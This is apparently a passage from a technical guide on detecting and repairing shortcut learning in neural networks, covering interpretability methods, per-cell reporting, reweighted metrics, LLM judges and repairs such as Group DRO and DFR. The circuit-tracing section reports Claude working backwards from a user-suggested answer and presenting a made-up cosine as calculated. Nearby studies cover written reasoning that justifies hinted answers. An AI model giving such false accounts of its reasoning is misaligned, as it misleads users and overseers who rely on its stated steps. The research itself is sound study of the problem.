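Pîslar and colleagues solve this by allowing different hypotheses for different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, no single informative hypothesis was fully accurate. For example, the hypothesis that a layer held the sum of the first two numbers correctly predicted the model's output for some swaps but not others.

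Their method assigns each input to one of several candidate algorithms:

1. Draw a graph for each candidate, with one point per input. Connect two inputs with a weight of 1 if swaps between them pass in both directions, 0.5 if they pass in only one, and 0 if they fail in both.
2. Choose the lowest acceptable accuracy, such as 95%.
3. For each candidate, rank the inputs by how well connected they are. Add them to a set in that order for as long as the average weight within the set stays at or above the chosen level.
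4. Assign the largest set to its candidate, remove those inputs from all the graphs, and repeat.
5. Assign any inputs left over to a trivial algorithm, which makes no claim about intermediate steps.

Step 3 is a *greedy* search, meaning it takes the best-looking input each time without reconsidering earlier choices. It is fast but may miss the largest possible set.

In the researchers' example with eight inputs, the required accuracy is only 40%. One candidate covers five inputs with 45% accuracy. The other passes no swaps among the remaining three, so the two together explain five of the eight inputs, or 62.5%.

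The share of inputs that a combination explains, which the researchers call its *strength*, trades off against its accuracy on those inputs, or *faithfulness*. The trivial algorithm is always perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Assigning every input to a single informative candidate explains all of them but may describe many wrongly. Reporting the share explained at several levels of faithfulness is therefore more useful than giving one score.

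The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. One algorithm evaluates the part in brackets and then negates it, while another first rewrites the expression as "X or not Y". The candidates described intermediate results of these two algorithms, which the researchers looked for in layer 10. At 100% faithfulness, one combination of candidates explained 75% of the inputs and another explained 88%, while the single candidates in these comparisons explained 50% or less. When the researchers required only 80% faithfulness, every candidate explained all the inputs, alone or in combination. That threshold is easy to meet because there are only two possible answers, so many swaps produce the expected one by coincidence.

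These results are promising, but they don't establish that the network uses different algorithms for different inputs. Many of the candidates differ in how far the calculation has progressed by layer 10. In one, the network still stores the word "not" separately, while in another, it has already applied "not" to X. The network might therefore follow the same steps on every input but reach them at different layers.

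The researchers also chose each set of inputs using the same swaps they later used to score it. This favours combinations of algorithms, because each added candidate gives the search another chance to fit an input by luck. For the logic task, the researchers trained the search for the relevant internal states on 4,096 pairs. The task's 64 inputs form only 4,096 ordered pairs, so the scored swaps probably overlapped heavily with the training pairs, which makes the problem worse. With a larger task, an evaluator could find a rule for which inputs belong to each algorithm and test it on new inputs.

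Finally, people have to supply the candidate mechanisms. The candidates in this study are all legitimate ways to reach the answer, so the method could not have identified a shortcut here. To look for one, an evaluator would have to add a candidate that uses the suspected cue to answer, and choose pairs for which it and the intended mechanism predict different outputs.

### Mechanisms that depend on position

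In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) chose their pairs this way for nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a simple version of their task, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. The researchers replace an internal state at the last token with one from a second text. In that text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

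| Mechanism | What the swapped state carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second person in the list" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The person called Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A direct pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

Since each mechanism predicts a different answer, and none predicts the original answer "tea", the output shows which one had the most influence.

Earlier studies, mostly of short lists, had concluded that models rely on position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 pairs and found that position dominated only near the beginning and end. In the middle, the positional mechanism explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. The same pattern appeared across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A formula combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' next-word probabilities.

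This is more useful to an evaluator than a list of which inputs belong to which algorithm, because the position of a fact is visible in the input. The evaluator can score the beginning, middle and end separately without looking inside the model again. But the shift from one mechanism to another is gradual, and all three can act on the same input, where their effects can reinforce or suppress one another.

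### Tracing a single answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used *circuit tracing* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku one prompt at a time. To replace part of the network, they trained 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as "Texas". For each prompt, they graphed which features influenced one another and the answer. Because the replacement is imperfect, they tested the main connections by changing the same features in the original model.

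For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it used the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The filtering tests for two-step questions described earlier are meant to rule out such shortcuts in advance, whereas circuit tracing showed that both mechanisms contributed to the same answer. It therefore makes more sense here to ask how much the answer depends on each path than which one produced it.

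The researchers also compared two math problems for which Claude's written steps looked like similar calculations. On the easy problem, Claude calculated the intermediate result it reported. The other problem required multiplying a cosine by 5, and the cosine was too hard for the model to calculate. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and reporting the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

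Circuit tracing can't yet show how common such cases are. Lindsey and colleagues report that its graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

Probes take less compute to run on many inputs. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used them on several families of models, with inserted hints of the kind also used in behavioural tests. The probes could detect that a model was writing a justification for a hinted answer even when the written reasoning didn't make this clear, and some could predict it before the model wrote anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, combined probes with changes to the model's internal activity and found that an instruction-tuned model's answer is often determined before it starts to reason in writing. The written reasoning may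 therefore not be what produced the answer, though an early answer isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the model's layers may have computed it properly.

### Circuits that fit on average

Many studies explain a behaviour by finding a circuit that reproduces it with the rest of the network disabled. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average fit over many inputs, so it can fail on particular kinds of input without anyone noticing.

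uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst failures of three published circuits from small models. They ran each circuit on 1,000 inputs. To disable the rest of the network, they replaced its activity with activity from each of 1,000 other inputs, which made a million combinations. They then measured the divergence between the circuit's probabilities for the next token and the full model's, where 0 means that they are identical.

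| What the model has to predict | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| The next parameter in a description of computer code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| A later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

In the first task, the model completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to". The worst failures often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. These objects are not unusual in the dataset, which has only eight objects, all equally common. The researchers suspect that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts.

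The circuit for years did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full model's. A large gap between average and maximum divergence therefore isn't enough to show that a circuit gives wrong answers, so an evaluator should also read the worst cases.

These tests were harsher than the original ones because the replacement activity could come from sentences with a different place and object. That may partly explain why even the average divergences are high.

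Another test is to find a circuit using one version of a task and try it on another. The researchers behind *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* did this for 136 pairs of task versions in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The versions differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. They scored each circuit by

fit = (circuit's score − score with everything disabled) / (full model's score − score with everything disabled)

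where each score measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. A fit of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

Each circuit worked on the other's inputs in only 43 of the 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. For example, one Qwen2.5-7B circuit had a fit of 0.93 when the question was about the first item in a list, but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. This is consistent with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the mechanism depends on position. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because the circuit that worked on both versions may include every necessary part of the other one.

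The same researchers tried to find such divisions automatically by clustering inputs according to which connections in the network mattered for each. This separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In the other pairs, circuits from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of inputs. The method may therefore find sharp divisions between mechanisms but miss subtle ones.

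### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with different connections may still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They searched for circuits separately for common and rare tokens, repeated each search three times, and found 75 circuits. The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different connections, but connections found for one set of tokens also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the token sets achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models apparently had several interchangeable routes for the same computation, and the searches found different ones.

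A method that never found different mechanisms would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues also tested networks known to have two mechanisms. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt when one signal was present and to answer from a memorised list when another was. In the six networks where they had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the search found different circuits, and these circuits differed in function.

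The results also depend on the level of detail at which a circuit is defined. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, rather than only those the search had selected, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections could hide what was missing from the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual neurons. In the median case, 88.6% of the components recurred across inputs to the same task, but only 3.9% of the neurons did. A reader could infer from the first figure that a model always uses one mechanism, or from the second that it uses a new one for nearly every input, but neither figure shows how many mechanisms there are, because overlap measures which parts are active, not what they compute.

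## Reporting the result and retesting after a repair

An evaluator who knows where a model takes a shortcut can still hide it by publishing a single overall score. Readers can see the shortcut only if the published results list each combination of regime and cue separately.

### What to publish

A complete set of results contains:

- the intended mechanism and the suspected cues, described precisely enough for someone else to sort the inputs the same way
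- the number of inputs in each cell and each cell's share of the test set
- the score and the reliance in each cell, with the counts behind them
- the inputs that the evaluator couldn't assign to a cell, with a score of their own
- the model's answer to every individual input, with that input's cell.

Leaving out the unassigned inputs can hide the failure. Suppose nobody can tell which way the cue points on the 30 cue-conflicting inputs in B, all of which model 1 gets wrong. If the evaluator drops them, model 1's accuracy rises from 93.5% to 96.4%, and it scores at least 95% in every remaining cell.

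Reporting the result for each input lets other people regroup the inputs when they suspect a new cue. It can also reveal that two models behave differently before anyone knows the cue. Models 1 and 2 both get 935 inputs right, but we would expect only one of them to be right on 54 of the inputs in B.

### Choosing a summary number

Readers usually also want a single figure. The table compares several such figures for the three constructed models, which have the same overall accuracy. Model 1 follows the cue on every input in B, model 2 never follows it, and model 3 follows it on a random 30% of all inputs.

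| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Equal-weight average of the four cells | 72.5% | 92.5% | 81.5% |
| Worst cell | 0% | 90% | 66.5% |
| Reweighted: B is 60% of inputs | 92% | 92% | 93.5% |
| Reweighted: B is 60% of inputs, and the cue agrees on half of B | 68% | 92% | 86.3% |

The overall average measures performance on inputs with the same mix as the test set, so rare cells barely affect it. The equal-weight average raises the weight of the failing cell from 3% to 25%, which makes the failure obvious. But a gain in one cell can cancel a loss in another, and the result depends on how the evaluator defines the cells. If the evaluator split each of the two A cells by hospital, model 1's equal-weight average would rise to 80% with no change to the model. The worst cell's score is low whenever the model fails in any listed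 cell, but it doesn't show how well the model does in the others.

The reweighted average estimates accuracy in expected use:

reweighted accuracy = Σ q(r, c) × a(r, c)

where a(r, c) is the measured accuracy in a cell and q(r, c) is the share of inputs expected to fall in it. Suppose B grows from 30% to 60% of inputs, and the cue still agrees with the right answer on 90% of each regime. The four shares become 0.36, 0.04, 0.54 and 0.06, and model 1's accuracy is

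0.36 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.54 × 1 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.92

Model 2 also gets 92%, so doubling the share of inputs from the regime in which model 1 takes the shortcut still leaves the two models with the same score. Their scores differ only when the cue becomes less reliable, as in the last row. An evaluator should therefore reweight by cue as well as by regime, and try several values for the cue's reliability if nobody knows what it will be.

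Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each cell stays the same. It also makes the average more uncertain when it gives a small cell more weight. Model 2 got 27 of 30 answers right in the B cue-conflicting cell, so the 95% interval for its accuracy there is 74% to 97%. The difference between those two ends changes the original average by 0.7 points but the average in the last row by 7 points, because the cell's weight has grown from 3% to 30%.

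Researchers sometimes reweight the average to match the training data instead of expected use. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) does this for Waterbirds, as Sagawa and colleagues did, so the two papers' averages are easier to compare.

The choice matters as much with real models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In one version of the data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. The network misclassified both images in one rare group and got the other 198 validation images right, for an accuracy of 99%. The equal-weight average was 75% and the worst-group accuracy was 0%. On a test set with 1,700 images per group, these figures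 were 55.3% and 9.2%. The validation average of 75% revealed the problem but understated it, because the other rare group also had only two images and the network happened to get both right.

### A judge that passed on average

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two answers by other models is better. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) checked whether such judges prefer one of two identical answers and whether they pick the answer a benchmark labels as better. In a test added to a later revision of their June paper, they gave 485 questions from six subsets of the benchmark RewardBench 2 to a version of Qwen3.5-35B. The judge saw each pair of different answers twice, once in each order.

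Under strict instructions, the judge had to declare a tie unless one answer was materially better. It passed both tests, never preferring one of two identical answers and choosing the benchmark's preferred answer in 773 of 970 comparisons (79.7%). But on questions about following precise instructions, it chose the preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (37.7%), compared with 87.6% on the other five subsets combined.

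Weighting the six subsets by expected use could have exposed this. If half of a developer's comparisons were about precise instructions, the expected agreement would be about 63%, well below the 75% the researchers required. Giving the subsets equal weight would not have exposed it, since that raises the score to 81.7%.

Usami and colleagues present the 37.7% as a description of these questions and give no interval. The 154 comparisons come from 77 questions, so they aren't independent. Counting each question once gives a rough 95% Wilson interval of 28% to 49%, still far below agreement on the other subsets. Ties also counted as failures, so the figure doesn't show that the judge usually chose the worse answer. It also doesn't show that the judge used a shortcut. Under neutral instructions, agreement on the same subset was 59.1%.

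Whether a tie is a serious failure depends on how the model is used. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-32B with 204 comparisons, strict instructions reduced wrong choices from 35 to 16 but increased ties from 1 to 67. If the one invalid reply is as bad as a wrong choice, strict instructions are better whenever a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. An evaluator who reweights results to match expected use should also state how bad each kind of error is.

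### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labelling new data takes time, so researchers have developed methods to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. One method finds a confidence threshold on familiar data, then uses the share of new inputs above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance.

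The methods did well on NICO++, a set of photographs with different kinds of background, where the average correlation was 0.71. On the worst groups of Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, the averages were 0.06, 0.04 and −0.25. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models were confidently wrong. For example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond.

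Some of these failures have a simpler cause. Two of the methods penalise a model when its answers aren't distributed like the labels in the familiar data. Every picture in a worst group has the same right answer, so these methods penalise a model that correctly gives that answer every time. Their correlations on Waterbirds were −0.96 and −0.88. Five other methods don't need a mix of right answers, but their correlations still averaged only 0.29, 0.28 and −0.50 on the three worst groups. The same five averaged 0.64 to 0.79 on single categories of PACS, where no strong cue defined the groups. This supports the view that cues are a large part of the problem, although PACS differs from the other datasets in many ways.

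*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a related failure in a method that predicts accuracy from how often models agree with one another. When the data contained a misleading cue, the models agreed more often than they were right, as one would expect if several models relied on the same cue and gave the same wrong answer. Predicting accuracy therefore doesn't replace labelling some cue-conflicting inputs.

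### Two common repairs

*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst, rather than the average loss as in ordinary training. In practice, it trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with high recent losses. It needs a group label for every training example. It also needs strong weight decay or early stopping, because a large network can otherwise memorise the rare examples and still fail on new ones.

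*Last-layer retraining* replaces only the last layer of a trained network, which turns the network's internal features into an answer, and trains the new layer on data held back from the original training. A version called deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses equal numbers of examples from each group. Last-layer retraining can work only if the earlier layers have already learned the intended feature. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the benefit comes mainly from the balance of the held-back data. Retraining on data with the same imbalance as the original training set didn't improve on ordinary training.

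Both repairs can help a great deal when the rare groups have enough examples. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 44.8% to 87.6% with Group DRO and to 89.9% with DFR. On Waterbirds, it rose from 74.1% to 86.3% with Group DRO and to 92.2% with DFR.

Delzer and Bender tested the same repairs with much less data. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each rare group. In the table, the first figure is the average accuracy across the four groups, weighted equally, and the second is the worst group's accuracy. In the "two-sided" versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, and in the "one-sided" versions it was unbalanced in only one class.

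| Task (cue) | Before repair | Group DRO | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, two-sided | 51.1 / 1.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling (watermark), two-sided | 51.3 / 7.3 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling (watermark), one-sided | 59.4 / 1.0 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair (sex), two-sided | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
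| Breast cancer (hospital), two-sided | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Breast cancer (hospital), one-sided | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 72.5 / 48.1 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the model changes its answer. A teacher then picks the edits that left the correct answer unchanged, and the model trains on those too. CFKD had the best equal-weight average in six of the seven rows. However, Bender helped develop it, and its teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, which the other repairs didn't have.

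Several repairs barely helped. DFR left the network nearly useless on the dark or bright squares whose background conflicted with the label. On blond hair, it slightly raised the equal-weight average, but accuracy on the worst group fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. That is four more mistakes on the group's 165 test images, which could easily be chance.

DFR did poorly partly because of the study's design. To keep the comparison equal, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. On follicles, by contrast, DFR had 93 images per group, the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them, and worst-group accuracy rose by almost 23 points.

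Choosing the settings was also unreliable. With two validation images in a rare group, one changed answer moves the equal-weight average by 12.5 points. In the two-sided smiling task, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the true group labels but 40.8% with labels from an automatic method. Only 20% of the images that this method put in one of the rare groups belonged there. Worse labels shouldn't make a repair better, so at least one of the two results is probably due largely to luck.

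### How a better score can mislead

A repair can raise worst-group accuracy by moving the decision threshold without changing which features the model uses. In a constructed example, a model scores each portrait and labels it "blond" if the score is above a threshold. Blond hair adds 1.5 to the score and dark hair subtracts 1.5, while a woman's face adds 1 and a man's subtracts 1. The total also includes random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold from 1 to 0. Reliance here is the share of labels that change when only the person's apparent sex changes.

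| Group | Accuracy, threshold 1 | Accuracy, threshold 0 | Reliance, threshold 1 | Reliance, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 93% | 99% | 62% | 30% |
| Blond men | 31% | 69% | 62% | 30% |
| Dark-haired women | 93% | 69% | 7% | 30% |
| Dark-haired men | nearly 100% | 99% | 7% | 30% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 31% to 69%, although the cue affects the score exactly as much as before. If 15% of the people are blond, average reliance doubles from 15% to 30%. An evaluator who edited only pictures of blond people would wrongly conclude that the repair had halved the model's reliance.

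*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) used this effect deliberately. It rescaled a trained model's scores for each class to choose a point on the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy, without further training. A fair comparison therefore uses the best threshold for the unrepaired model too, and attributes to the repair only the improvement beyond that.

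The model may also switch to another cue. Suppose a model scores a picture of a bird by adding 2 points for the bird, 3 for the background and 4 for a watermark, and subtracting the points instead for any cue that conflicts with the label. If only the watermark conflicts, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the answer is right. A repair that removes the background's influence also removes the 3 points that were offsetting the watermark, so the total falls to 2 − 4 = −2 and the answer is wrong.

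Alavi found this effect in a network trained on real bird photographs with both background and watermark cues. Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark conflicted with the label fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are cues to the type of car. A repair that gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 20.0% to 71.2%. It closed the gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the object to 16.4 points.

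### Which tests to repeat

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual test of a repair shows only that a model avoids a known shortcut, and not that it uses meaningful features instead. A fuller retest repeats most of the original evaluation:

1. Score every cell again, including those that were fine before, on inputs that played no part in the repair or in choosing its settings.
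2. Edit the cue again, with the same controls, in every regime and for every right answer. Record how far the model's score moves as well as whether the answer changes.
3. Edit other plausible cues, both alone and together. In one of Alavi's experiments, a network used eight cues at once, so changing one rarely changed the answer. A test that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight.
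4. Search for failing groups again, since the repair may have created new ones. Gourabathina and colleagues also evaluate repairs by using only some of the groups to choose settings and then scoring all of them, which shows whether the benefit extends to groups that nobody listed.
5. Remove what the intended mechanism needs, for example by covering the bird. If the model still does much better than guessing, it is probably using some other cue.
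6. Repeat the repair with several random seeds, because one successful run may not be typical.

Last-layer retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a probe will find the cue there as easily as before, even if the new last layer ignores it. A test inside the network can show whether the cue still affects the answer only if it intervenes on the activity that encodes the cue.
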